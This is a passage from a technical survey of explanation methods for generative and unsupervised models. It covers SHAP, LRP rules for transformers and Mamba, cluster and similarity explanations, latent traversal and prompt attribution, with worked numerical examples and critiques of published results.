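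The highest-ranked genes and latent variables mattered to classification. A model trained on only the 20 genes that ranked highest across all tumour types was 87.1% accurate, against 56.1% for 20 random genes and 96.9% for all the genes. Disrupting the highest-ranked latent variable for a tumour type lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points on average, while disrupting the top three together lowered it by 96. The same latent variable also depended on different genes in different tumours, so giving it a single label would be misleading. For example, variable 42 relied on immune genes in lung cancer and mainly on genes for blood circulation in breast cancer.

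The choice of reference samples also mattered. When Withnell and colleagues explained breast cancer predictions using random training samples as the reference and then using normal breast tissue, only 25 of the top 50 genes were the same. Both lists can be correct because they reflect different comparisons. Genes typical of breast tissue score highly against random samples because they distinguish breast tumours from other tissues. These genes cancel out when the reference is normal breast tissue, so the high-scoring genes are those that distinguish the tumour from normal tissue.

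The team also explained clusters in the latent space, using the mean of one latent variable as the target. This target did not come from a classifier, but the explanation still depended on labels, because the team picked the variable that best separated two known subtypes of breast cancer and used one subtype as the reference for the other. The top genes matched known differences between the subtypes. However, Deep SHAP scores depend on how far each gene's activity is from the reference, so genes that differ between the subtypes would tend to score highly for many latent variables. The match is therefore weak evidence about what this variable encodes.

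More recent work applies SHAP to encoders without a classifier. *X-CAL* (2026) explains each latent variable of a model of fluid flow, using 7,000 flow snapshots as the reference, and links three of the variables to different energetic regions near an obstacle. *CLAIRE* (2026) explains an autoencoder for industrial sensor data and ranks the sensors by averaging the absolute scores over all 64 or 32 latent variables. As with the label-free scores, stretching one latent axis could change that ranking. *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* (2025) instead uses a supervised target. It divides a prediction of a material's properties among a VAE's latent variables, so it explains the predictor that uses them.

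Janizek, Spiro and colleagues (2023), in *PAUSE*, explain the decoder instead. They divide the reconstruction error among the latent variables, with no classifier or labels. If z is the latent code, z′ a baseline code and g the decoder, then the error is ℓ(z) = ‖x − g(z)‖² and latent variable i scores

φᵢ(z) = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂ℓ(z′ + α(z − z′))/∂zᵢ dα

This is Integrated Gradients applied to the decoder. It computes the Aumann–Shapley value, which is related to the Shapley value but has each player join gradually instead of all at once. The baseline is zero or the average code, which suits this target because the scores then show how much each variable improves the reconstruction compared with reconstructing a typical cell.

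In the two-input example, the code for (2, 1) is (3, 1), and the error falls from 5 at the zero baseline to 0. The first latent variable accounts for 4.5 of the reduction and the second for 0.5. Stretching a latent axis does not change such scores, which is an advantage over averaging encoder scores, but rotating the axes does. With the rotated code, the two variables account for reductions of 4 and 1.

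Janizek and colleagues mainly used VAEs whose latent variables each belong to a known biological pathway, so a high-ranking variable already has a name. On three single-cell datasets, their scores were better at identifying the variables that mattered most for reconstruction than four alternatives, including a random ranking and a ranking by how well each variable separated labelled groups. One of their two tests replaced latent variables with their averages and measured the rise in error, which is close to the quantity the method divides among the latent variables. The other test trained new models on only the top pathways, so it is more independent of the method.

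Janizek and colleagues then analysed brain samples from studies of Alzheimer's disease. The top-ranked latent variable belonged to oxidative phosphorylation, which cells use to produce energy, and four of its top 20 genes encode parts of mitochondrial Complex I. In worms that produce a toxic protein associated with Alzheimer's, suppressing any of 13 related genes delayed paralysis. Few explanations of generative models have led to an experiment like this. The controls were worms given an empty version of the gene-suppressing treatment and worms with daf-2 suppressed, which was already known to protect them. Janizek and colleagues did not report suppressing genes from low-ranked pathways, so the experiment supports Complex I as a drug target more than it supports the ranking.

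### The cost in model calls

Computing exact Shapley values requires v for every subset of features. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and with a background set of 200 records, each subset needs 200 passes through the model, or about 210 million passes in all. Conditional draws also require sampling from a different distribution for each subset. Chen and colleagues found that even for a linear model with Gaussian features, the computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of features, though most of it can be reused for every input.

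Kernel SHAP, which Antwarg and colleagues and Bodria and colleagues used, reduces the number of subsets. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear model to the target's values on altered copies, but the weight of a copy that keeps k of n features is fixed at

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. With ten features, a copy that keeps one feature or nine has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. With these weights, a fit to all the subsets gives the exact Shapley values, and a fit to a sample of them gives an estimate. A thousand subsets and 200 background records would take 200,000 passes. An encoder returns all its latent means in one pass, so the same passes can explain every latent variable. A text generator is far more expensive if it has to write a new answer for each altered prompt, which is why MExGen's version of SHAP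 considers only nearby parts of the text.

Takeishi instead averaged over randomly chosen orderings. Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP avoid subsets by using the network's internal activity or gradients, so their running time depends on the number of reference samples and hardly on the number of features, which makes 58,043 genes manageable. Both methods require access to the network's weights, and neither generally gives exact Shapley values for a nonlinear network.

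### When the players are data contributors

Some Shapley values for generative models score the contributors of training data rather than input features. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) divides a property of a text-to-image model among the people or organisations that supplied its training data. In this case, v(S) is the property's value for a model trained only on data from the contributors in S. The scores could help decide how to pay 258 artists whose paintings improved a model, but they do not show which word in a prompt, or which part of the starting noise, led to a particular image.

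Each subset also requires a new model. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on one subset of the artists and measuring the result took 129 minutes, so the 700 subsets in the experiment would have taken about nine weeks. Lu and colleagues instead prompt the full model using only the names of the artists in the subset, which takes 11 minutes per subset. They assume that the full model reproduces an artist's style much as a model trained without the other artists would. They then fit decision trees to the results and calculate Shapley values from the trees. In synthetic tests with ten players and strong interactions, this method had an error of 0.010, compared with 0.085 for Kernel SHAP. Both methods used 512 queries, half the number of possible subsets.

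In a medical test, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on skin images from ten hospitals. The target was the correlation between sex and melanoma in the generated images, both predicted by classifiers. It was 0.21, and the scores pointed to one hospital, whose images often contained dark hair. Retraining without that hospital's images brought the correlation close to zero.

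## LRP: passing relevance backwards through the network

LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, so it is much faster than LIME and SHAP, and the analyst doesn't have to choose replacement values for missing features. But it needs access to the network's weights and a suitable rule for every operation in the network. The original rule fails for several operations in generative models.

### The basic rule

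Let xᵢ be the value of neuron i, wᵢⱼ the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, and bⱼ the bias, a constant that neuron j adds to its inputs. If Rⱼ is the relevance that neuron j has already received, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. An activation function with one input and one output, such as ReLU, passes its relevance back unchanged. If there are no biases, the total relevance is the same in every layer. This property is called conservation, and it is LRP's version of completeness.

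The two-input encoder f(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) maps the input (2, 1) to the code (3, 1). The label-free target is 9 + 1 = 10, so the two units start with relevances of 9 and 1. The inputs contribute 2 and 1 to the first unit and 2 and −1 to the second.

| | From the first unit | From the second unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| x₂ | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 1 | 10 |

These are the scores that SHAP gives with a baseline of zero.

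If the first unit has a bias of 3, its value rises to 6 and its starting relevance to 36. The inputs still contribute 2 and 1, so they receive 12 and 6, and the bias absorbs the other 18. Adding the second unit's 2 and −1 gives final scores of 14 and 5, which sum to 19, 18 less than the target of 37. That difference is the value of the label-free target when both inputs are zero, so in this encoder the bias acts as the baseline. In a deep network, biases in every layer absorb relevance, and the missing amount need not match the output for any particular baseline.

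The basic rule is also unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the input is (2, 1.99), the second unit's value is only 0.01. If a later layer gave that unit a relevance of 1, the inputs would receive 200 and −199. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε, with the same sign as zⱼ, to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the scores shrink to 18.18 and −18.09, but they now sum to 0.09 instead of 1.

A third version, the gamma rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions when a neuron's value is positive. With γ = 1, which doubles them, the input (2, 1) gets scores of 7.33 and 2.67 instead of 8 and 2. Both pairs sum to 10, so conservation alone does not determine the scores. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) shows that several classic LRP rules solve the same optimisation problem. Each finds the flow of relevance that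 conserves the total and best matches a reference flow computed from the forward pass. This gives the rules a stronger theoretical basis, but the analyst still has to choose the reference.

### Models without labels

LRP needs a network, and many unsupervised models are not networks. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, solved this for k-means clustering by rewriting the trained model as a network that gives exactly the same output. They call the method NEON. K-means assigns a point x to the cluster with the nearest centre, so the evidence for cluster c over a competitor k is

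‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μₖ) · x + ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

where μ_c and μₖ are the cluster centres. The squared terms in x cancel, leaving an ordinary linear neuron. A second layer takes a soft minimum over all the competitors, because a point belongs to c only if c beats every one of them. On the way back, the soft minimum sends most of the relevance to the closest competitor.

For example, suppose a point lies on its own cluster's centre at (2, 1), and the only other cluster's centre is at (0, 0). The evidence, 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 5, equals 5. The basic rule assigns a relevance of 8 to x₁, 2 to x₂ and −5 to the bias.

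The analyst can also follow the relevance through one competitor at a time. For an image of a handwritten 3, this showed which pixels ruled out a 5. On messages from 20 newsgroups, the clusters matched the newsgroups poorly, with a purity of 45%. But NEON traced the placement of two messages from different groups in the same cluster to words such as "evidence", "court" and "warrant", so the cluster had a sensible theme that the labels did not capture.

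The same approach works for a simple density model. D2Neighbors, an anomaly detector, scores an image x by a soft minimum of its squared distances to the training images u₁, …, u_N:

o(x) = −(1/γ) log[(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²)]

Here γ controls how strongly the nearest images dominate. Up to constants, the score is the negative log-likelihood under a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian around every training image. LRP first divides the score among the training images, giving most of it to the nearest ones, and then among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences. An analyst could approximate a VAE's log-likelihood in the same way by replacing the training images with images decoded from random codes, but might need an enormous number of codes before any decoded to an image close to x.

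For representations, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced BiLRP. It explains the inner product of two inputs' codes by giving a score to each pair of features, one from each input:

Rᵢᵢ′ = Σₘ LRPᵢ(fₘ, x) · LRPᵢ′(fₘ, x′)

where LRPᵢ(fₘ, x) is feature i's score when LRP explains latent variable m. In the two-input example, the LRP scores are (2, 1) for the first latent variable and (2, −1) for the second. If we compare the input with itself, the pair (x₁, x₁) scores 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8 and the pair (x₂, x₂) scores 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. The mixed pairs score 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0. When conservation holds, summing over the second input's features gives the label-free scores, so BiLRP adds detail to them by showing which features match which.

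BiLRP requires a separate LRP pass for each latent variable and each input. Eberle and colleagues reduced the computation for a large image network by randomly projecting its features to 100 dimensions. They also proved that BiLRP conserves the similarity score, but only for ReLU networks without biases.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP and LRP to look for similar behaviour in models trained without task labels. They studied four image encoders and two anomaly detectors. The encoders were CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions; PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical scans; and SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learned by matching altered copies of the same image. The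 anomaly detectors were D2Neighbors and PatchCore, which compares image patches using features from a pre-trained network.

BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP rated two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar partly because both had text printed on them. CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. In photographs from fish categories, all three general-purpose encoders responded to the people, not to the fish.

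To explain D2Neighbors, Kauffmann and colleagues added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back. The step leaves the anomaly score unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to frequencies as well as pixels. Much of the relevance that LRP assigned to the irrelevant background came from high frequencies, which represent fine detail.

They then measured how well the models performed when each of these features stopped being useful. The table gives accuracy in percent for the encoders, each combined with a simple classifier, and F1 scores for the anomaly detectors.

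| Model | Task | Suspect feature | Change in the data | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP | COVID-19 | Printed text | Only the more varied of two image sources | 88.6 | 75.2 | – |
| CLIP | Trucks | Logo | Logo added to every image | 85.0 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| SimCLR | Fish | People | Only images with people | 82.2 | 78.6 | – |
| Barlow Twins | Fish | People | Only images with people | 83.1 | 75.6 | – |
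| Supervised network | Fish | – | Only images with people | 86.2 | 84.2 | – |
| D2Neighbors | Factory defects | Fine detail | Smoother image resizing | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | Factory defects | Fine detail | Smoother image resizing | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Smoother resizing raised the share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed from 4% to 26%, even though it improved the images. Blurring the model's inputs fixed the problem. Removing the features in an early layer that responded most to text fixed CLIP's problem.

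The best evidence that LRP had found real problems is that repairs targeting the features it highlighted recovered the lost performance. The fish results are less clear, because Barlow Twins lost far more accuracy than the supervised network but SimCLR lost only 1.6 points more. The COVID-19 classifier wrongly flagged 40% of uninfected patients from the more varied source, but the test set had only 25 of them.

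None of these models generates images. The study strongly supports using LRP on encoders and simple density models, but does not test it on decoders.

### Rules for transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through attention. An attention layer computes

O = A · V, where A = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d)

Q, K and V are linear functions of the token vectors, and d is the length of each row of Q and K. Each row of A holds one token's attention weights over the others. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and layer normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations in these models. It introduced a method known as CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through V. This is stable, but it assigns no relevance to features for their effect on the attention weights.

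Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the whole attention layer.

Products are a problem because gradient times input gives each factor credit for the entire product. For 2 × 3 = 6, each factor would receive 6, doubling the total. AttnLRP gives each factor an equal share, here 3, which is also its Shapley value with a baseline of zero.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged, so contributions computed from the gradient sum to nearly zero, and a bias term absorbs more than 99% of the relevance. AttnLRP passes relevance straight through the division, which has the same effect as treating the standard deviation as a constant. HiLRP does the same for cosine similarity.

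The softmax function turns a list of n numbers into shares that add up to 1. When all the numbers are zero, each share is still 1/n, so part of the output does not come from the input. AttnLRP leaves that part in a bias term, which breaks strict conservation. Earlier methods enforced conservation by passing relevance to numbers that were zero, and the next step back then divided by zero. In one example, their scores reached about 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

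Achtibat and colleagues tested the rankings by removing parts of the input in two orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, and measuring the gap between the two output curves. A larger gap indicates a better ranking.

| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
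| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1.61 | 9.79 | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 |

The next-word column matters most because it tests a generative model on the task it was trained for. In the vision column, the gamma rule probably explains most of AttnLRP's lead, since adding it to CP-LRP raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06. Kernel SHAP scored 4.71 on the vision transformer and needed too much compute to run on the language models.

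AttnLRP also gives a relevance score to every hidden neuron. In Phi-1.5, a small language model, Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find a neuron that helped the model complete "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. The amplification alone might have produced that result, so the demonstration is better evidence of the second neuron's role than of the first's.

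### Rules for Mamba and later work

Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that reads a sequence while updating a running state hₜ:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Mamba's matrices Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ depend on the input, so each step multiplies two input-dependent quantities. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three places where gradient times input fails to conserve relevance. The method treats the matrices as constants, and does the same for one factor in the activation function SiLU, which multiplies a number by a value between 0 and 1. Mamba also multiplies its output by a gate, and there the method halves the relevance to prevent double counting.

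On ImageNet photographs, MambaLRP scored 4.715 on a test similar to Achtibat and colleagues', against 2.548 for a simpler version of LRP. The score fell to 0.144 without the fix for the matrices, but only to 4.022 without the gate fix and 4.618 without the SiLU fix. Conservation therefore matters much more at the matrices than at the gate or the SiLU.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used LRP to explain text Mamba generated. They gave a 130-million-parameter model 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens and traced each of the next ten tokens it generated back to the document. Most of the relevance went to the last few tokens, but some was spread throughout the document. For instance, when the model generated the year of an album's release, LRP highlighted dates much earlier in the document.

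Transformers need information about word order, and many get it by adding a position vector to each token's vector. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier methods discarded the position vector's share of the relevance. They add that share to the token's score. They wrote a separate rule for models such as Llama 3, which encode position by rotating Q and K. They report clear improvements over AttnLRP on text and images. However, they drop negative contributions from the final scores, so the scores no longer add up to the output.

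To reduce the work of writing rules for each new architecture, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of elementary operations that deep learning software already records to compute gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to forecasting models, where the target can be a predicted mean instead of a class or word score.

Some language models use hard routing, which sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks, or experts. Gibaru and Nyiri give a simple example with one input, z, and two experts. If z is positive, the first expert outputs z + 1, and if z is negative, the second outputs 2z − 1. At z = 0.01, LRP within the chosen expert gives z a relevance of 0.01 and the bias a relevance of 1. The relevance of z is small even though changing z to −0.01 would switch experts and move the output from 1.01 to −1.02. Gibaru and Nyiri extend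 the mathematics of gradients to such jumps, but they tested their rules only on image classifiers.

### Sampling, skip connections and denoising

A VAE draws each latent variable as z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise and the encoder supplies μ and σ. LRP's rules for sums and products apply to this formula, but the results are not very useful.

| Noise ε | z | Relevance of μ | Relevance of σ | Relevance of ε |
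|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The score for σ changes sign with the noise ε and averages zero over many draws, even though σ determines how much the samples vary. LRP does not pass the relevance of ε any further back, because no input produced the noise.

The encoder usually computes σ from its log-variance u, as σ = exp(u/2). Training pulls σ towards 1 and therefore u towards 0. If the exponential function passes all of σ's relevance to u, the next step back divides by a number close to zero, which is the failure that Achtibat and colleagues found in earlier rules for softmax. A rule that leaves part of the relevance in a bias would prevent this, but explaining μ and leaving out the sampling is simpler.

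Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, giving y = x + F(x). LRP divides the relevance of y between the two terms in proportion to their values. If x = 10 and F(x) = −9, a relevance of 1 becomes 10 for the direct path and −9 for the layer. These scores still sum to 1, but they are large and have opposite signs, and the epsilon rule reduces their size only by absorbing relevance.

Diffusion models make this much worse. Each step of a deterministic sampler scales up the current image and subtracts a multiple of the noise that the network predicts. One common training schedule adds noise over 1,000 steps, with a variance that rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the end, the original image has shrunk to about 1/157 of its strength, so the sampler scales up by a factor of about 157 in total. If a pixel starts as noise with a value of 1 and ends with a value of 0.5, the basic rule sends a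 relevance of 157 along the direct path to the starting noise and −156.5 into the network's predictions. Both are over 300 times larger in magnitude than the pixel value being explained. The arithmetic is correct, but these relevances mostly reflect how the sampler removes noise.

LRP also needs the activations of every layer at every step. Software can recompute them when needed instead of storing them, which saves memory but requires extra passes through the network.

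A basic GAN generator is easier, because it makes no random draws after the noise vector and existing rules cover its convolutions, activation functions and normalisation layers. But the AttnLRP and MambaLRP papers include no tests on a GAN generator, a VAE decoder or a full diffusion run. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose members developed both methods, ran a project on understanding deep generative models. The institute's *Making ML models more transparent* describes results for transformers, Mamba and representations, and mentions other generative models only as possible future applications.

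### Equivalent networks can get different scores

LRP follows the steps of a calculation, so two networks that always give the same output can receive different explanations. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. AttnLRP's rule splits the relevance of each multiplication equally between its two factors.

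| Order of calculation | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Setting any one of the numbers to zero reduces the output by 24, so nothing about the function itself justifies ranking one above another.

The problem also arises in trained networks. Without softmax, attention can compute (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) and get the same result. You et al. trained a small network of this kind on handwritten digits and applied AttnLRP to both versions. The two sets of relevance scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Standard attention includes softmax, which prevents this particular reordering, so the experiment does not show how large the effect is in a real language model.

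One reply is to put the network into a standard form before explaining it. For image classifiers, researchers merge each batch normalisation layer into the preceding convolution, which removes one source of disagreement. You et al. similarly suggest treating larger parts of an attention layer as single operations. In the last row of the table, handling all three factors together gives equal scores. But someone still has to decide which operations belong together. The method in *Always Keep Your Promises* doesn't use rules written for whole layers, so its scores could be more sensitive to how a programmer wrote the model.

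In NEON, the choice of network is part of the explanation. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues found two equivalent networks for a more flexible version of k-means and picked the one with a linear first layer, because its neurons detect recognisable directions in the data. This is reasonable if the analyst states the choice, but it is harder to reconcile with how Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP. They trained a network to count matching digits in two sequences and compared its explanations with those of a hand-written program that did the same. They reasoned that exact functional copies should have the same explanation, but LRP does not guarantee this.

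The objection largely does not apply to the basic rule in networks built only from linear, ReLU and max-pooling units. Gibaru and Nyiri show that the rule equals gradient times input in these networks, and the gradient, where it exists, depends only on the function. But gradients are noisy in deep networks. When Gibaru and Nyiri applied a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001, the basic rule's map for an image classifier changed by 1.5%, while maps from the other rules changed by about 0.1% or less. The variants that give steadier and more accurate rankings do so by departing from the gradient, which makes them depend on the implementation.

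A method can give equivalent networks the same scores and still be inaccurate. In You and colleagues' digit experiment, Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both versions of the network, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing each pixel. AttnLRP's correlations for the two versions were 0.07 and −0.07.

You and colleagues also compared LRP methods on BERT, an older language model, using the effect of removing one word at a time as the standard. On short film reviews, CP-LRP's correlation with that standard was 0.52 and AttnLRP's was 0.22. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The standard is questionable, because when You and colleagues removed many words in order of importance, rankings based on single removals did worse than both LRP methods, scoring less than half as much on the longer reviews. Removing one word at a time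 misses the importance of words that carry the same information, as in the two sentences that state the same fact.

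## Explaining the generator: from latent code, noise or prompt to sample

Unlike an encoder, a generator may take meaningless noise as input and return thousands of numbers. An analyst could use SHAP to divide one pixel's brightness among a GAN's noise values, but the scores would be for variables with no clear meaning. Most explanations of generators instead describe how changing an input affects the sample, or focus on the prompt, the one input people can read.

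### Latent traversal

Latent traversal changes one latent variable, holds the others fixed and compares the decoded samples. The two-input example has the decoder x₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and x₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/2. Keeping z₁ at 3 and moving z₂ from −3 to 3 gives five samples:

| z₂ | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| x₂ | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

If x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of a bar's right and left edges, the bar moves right. Traversal needs no labels, baseline or target, and it comes close to what Treppner and colleagues wanted from a local explanation.

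This decoder is linear, so raising z₂ has the same effect from every starting point, but in a nonlinear decoder the effect may depend on the starting point. If x₁ were z₁ × z₂, raising z₂ by 1 would raise x₁ by 3 when z₁ is 3 and lower it by 3 when z₁ is −3. An analyst therefore has to repeat the traversal from several codes before saying what a variable does in general. Some combinations of latent values may also be off-distribution, because values that are plausible individually may never occur together in the codes of real data. The result also depends on the choice of latent axes, as every explanation of a single latent variable does.

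Diffusion models have no short code to traverse. Stable Diffusion v1.5 starts from 16,384 noise values for a standard image, and changing one of them makes almost no visible difference, so researchers look for directions that change many values together.

### Describing a traversal with a language model

*LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Kanjiani and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o, a language model that can also read images, to describe how the samples change, which a person would otherwise have to do. For a VAE, it moves one variable from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.5 and shows GPT-4o the five decoded images. For a diffusion model, it moves along a chosen direction at five strengths. GPT-4o then describes the pattern in a sentence or writes "No clear explanation".

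Two additions are meant to make the descriptions more reliable. The first is a hint based on the model's design. In a disentangled model, a variable should have the same effect whatever the other variables are, so GPT-4o receives two rows of images, with another variable changed in one of them, and a statement that both rows show the same pattern. The second is a consistency check, in which GPT-4o answers several times. If the answers' average cosine similarity is below 0.2617, the method reports that there is no clear explanation. Otherwise, it reports the answer most similar to the rest.

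Three annotators wrote reference descriptions. The table gives ROUGE-L scores (0 to 100), which measure how much wording two texts share in the same order. β-TCVAE is a VAE designed for disentanglement, and DDPM is a plain diffusion model.

| Model and images | GPT-4o alone | Without the hint | Without the consistency check | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE, 3D Shapes | 29.8 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 49.1 |
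| β-TCVAE, dSprites | 16.2 | 18.7 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| DDPM, faces | 3.5 | 4.2 | 27.4 | 35.3 |
| Stable Diffusion, faces | 23.9 | 24.1 | 35.4 | 40.9 |

Without the hint, the method barely improves on GPT-4o alone. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge of the model's design is essential. Another possibility is that the hint helps by indicating that a pattern exists, since without it GPT-4o often answered that there was no clear explanation. The annotators saw the same prompts, so the hint may have influenced their descriptions in the same way.

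The hint is also false whenever a variable is entangled, and Locatello and colleagues found that entanglement depends heavily on the random seed used in training. For Stable Diffusion, the hint names the property in question, so it is not surprising that when the property was "young appearance", the descriptions of all three leading directions mentioned youth.

The scores thus measure agreement with people who looked at the same pictures, not whether a description would predict the next traversal. 3D Shapes and dSprites include the factors that produced each image, so comparing the descriptions with those factors was possible and would have been more informative. Newer language models probably describe images better than GPT-4o, but that would not fix the problem with the hint.

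### Attributing an image to the words of a prompt

In Stable Diffusion and similar systems, the prompt enters through cross-attention, which assigns every token in the prompt a weight at each location in the developing image. The weights at a location add up to 1. DAAM, a method from 2022, collects these weights over the network's layers and denoising steps, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up to produce a heatmap for each word. This takes little more computation than generating the image.

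A large attention weight need not mean a large effect, because the network multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the token. If one token has a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 2, their contributions have lengths of 0.07 and 0.6. The text encoder also mixes information between words before the image network receives them, so the vector at "car" may carry information from "red". Kang and colleagues, who study models that take images as input, cite earlier findings that attention is often unfaithful and that people can manipulate it without changing a model's predictions. DAAM's maps are probably more useful for showing where a word's object appears than for showing how much the word mattered.

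Path methods measure a word's effect on a number more directly. They can move from the embedding of an empty prompt to that of the real one and add up each token's effect along the way. *Attribution Methods for Explainability of Predictive and Deep Generative Diffusion Models* (Yadeta, 2025) combined Integrated Gradients and Aumann–Shapley values with cross-attention maps. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, a model from 2022, the combination made modest gains over DF-RISE and DF-CAM, two other attribution methods for diffusion models. It improved a deletion score by 9.1% and an insertion score, which measures the effect of adding the highest-ranked features first, by 12.4%.

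Methods for text do not always carry over to images. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores the tokens in a language model's context by matching them exactly with other tokens, and it reports that finding such matches in images remains an open problem. Lu and colleagues identify each contributor of training data by a prompt tag, such as an artist's name, but their Shapley values score the contributor's data rather than the tag.

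Many current systems also rewrite the prompt before generating anything. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) gives an example from the image generator HiDream-O1. The user's prompt described a person who had chosen between a family celebration and an enjoyable personal plan. HiDream's refiner turned this into a joyful person standing on a mountain summit, with no mention of family. An attribution that starts from the refined prompt therefore cannot give "family" a score, although the user wrote it. To learn why the system drew a mountain, it is better to start from the user's words and explain the refiner and the diffusion model together, but the analyst then has to run both for every altered prompt.

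### Removing words from an editing instruction

If the analyst can only send prompts and receive images, perturbation is the natural approach. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, a master's thesis by Zeinab Dehghani, applies a version of LIME to models that edit an existing image according to a written instruction. The method removes words from the instruction, runs the editor on the same image and measures how far each result is from the original edit. It compares the images' features in the vision network DINOv2 using the Wasserstein distance, the minimum work needed to turn one distribution into another. As in LIME, a weighted linear model then gives each word a score.

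Dehghani tested three editors with ten instructions on one image and one instruction on ten images, using 30 altered copies of the instruction each time. To check the scores, she marked the keywords in each instruction as relevant and all other words as irrelevant. In the first two columns of the table, 1 means all keywords ranked above all other words, and 0.5 is chance. The last column shows how much of the variation in distance the linear model explained for one instruction, "Transform the weather to make it snowing", with 64 altered copies.

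| Editor | Ten instructions | Ten images | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-Pix2Pix | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Img2Img-Turbo | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Diffusers-Inpaint | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The first two results are encouraging, but the keyword labels mark the words a good editor should respond to, which may differ from the words an editor actually responds to. If Diffusers-Inpaint ignored "snowing", a faithful explanation would give that word a low score and fail the test. Dehghani attributes the low R² to the editor's poor performance, which is consistent with this possibility. The test therefore cannot distinguish a bad explanation from a bad editor. A stability test did not distinguish them either, because appending "###" to the instruction gave all three editors the same stability score of 0.85, including the one whose behaviour the linear model hardly captured.

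More altered copies did not improve the fit. For Instruct-Pix2Pix, R² fell from 0.78 with 32 copies to 0.51 with 256. Some drop is normal because a model can easily overfit a few data points, but adjusted R² also fell, from 0.71 to 0.50. With 256 copies, a sum of separate word effects left about half of the variation unexplained. Words in a short instruction depend on each other. For example, "snowing" may do little without "make it".

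The procedure discards altered instructions whose results do not differ significantly from the original edit, which could also bias the scores. If removing "the" changes nothing, the instruction without "the" is the best evidence that the word does not matter, so the procedure should keep it.

### How the answer changes with the denoising step

A diffusion model uses the prompt at every denoising step, and a word can matter at one step and hardly at all at another. A model of a single pixel shows why. Suppose the pixel's brightness has an average of 2 when the prompt contains "snow" and 0 when it does not, with a variance of 1 in both cases. At each step, the network receives

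√a × (clean pixel) + √(1 − a) × (noise)

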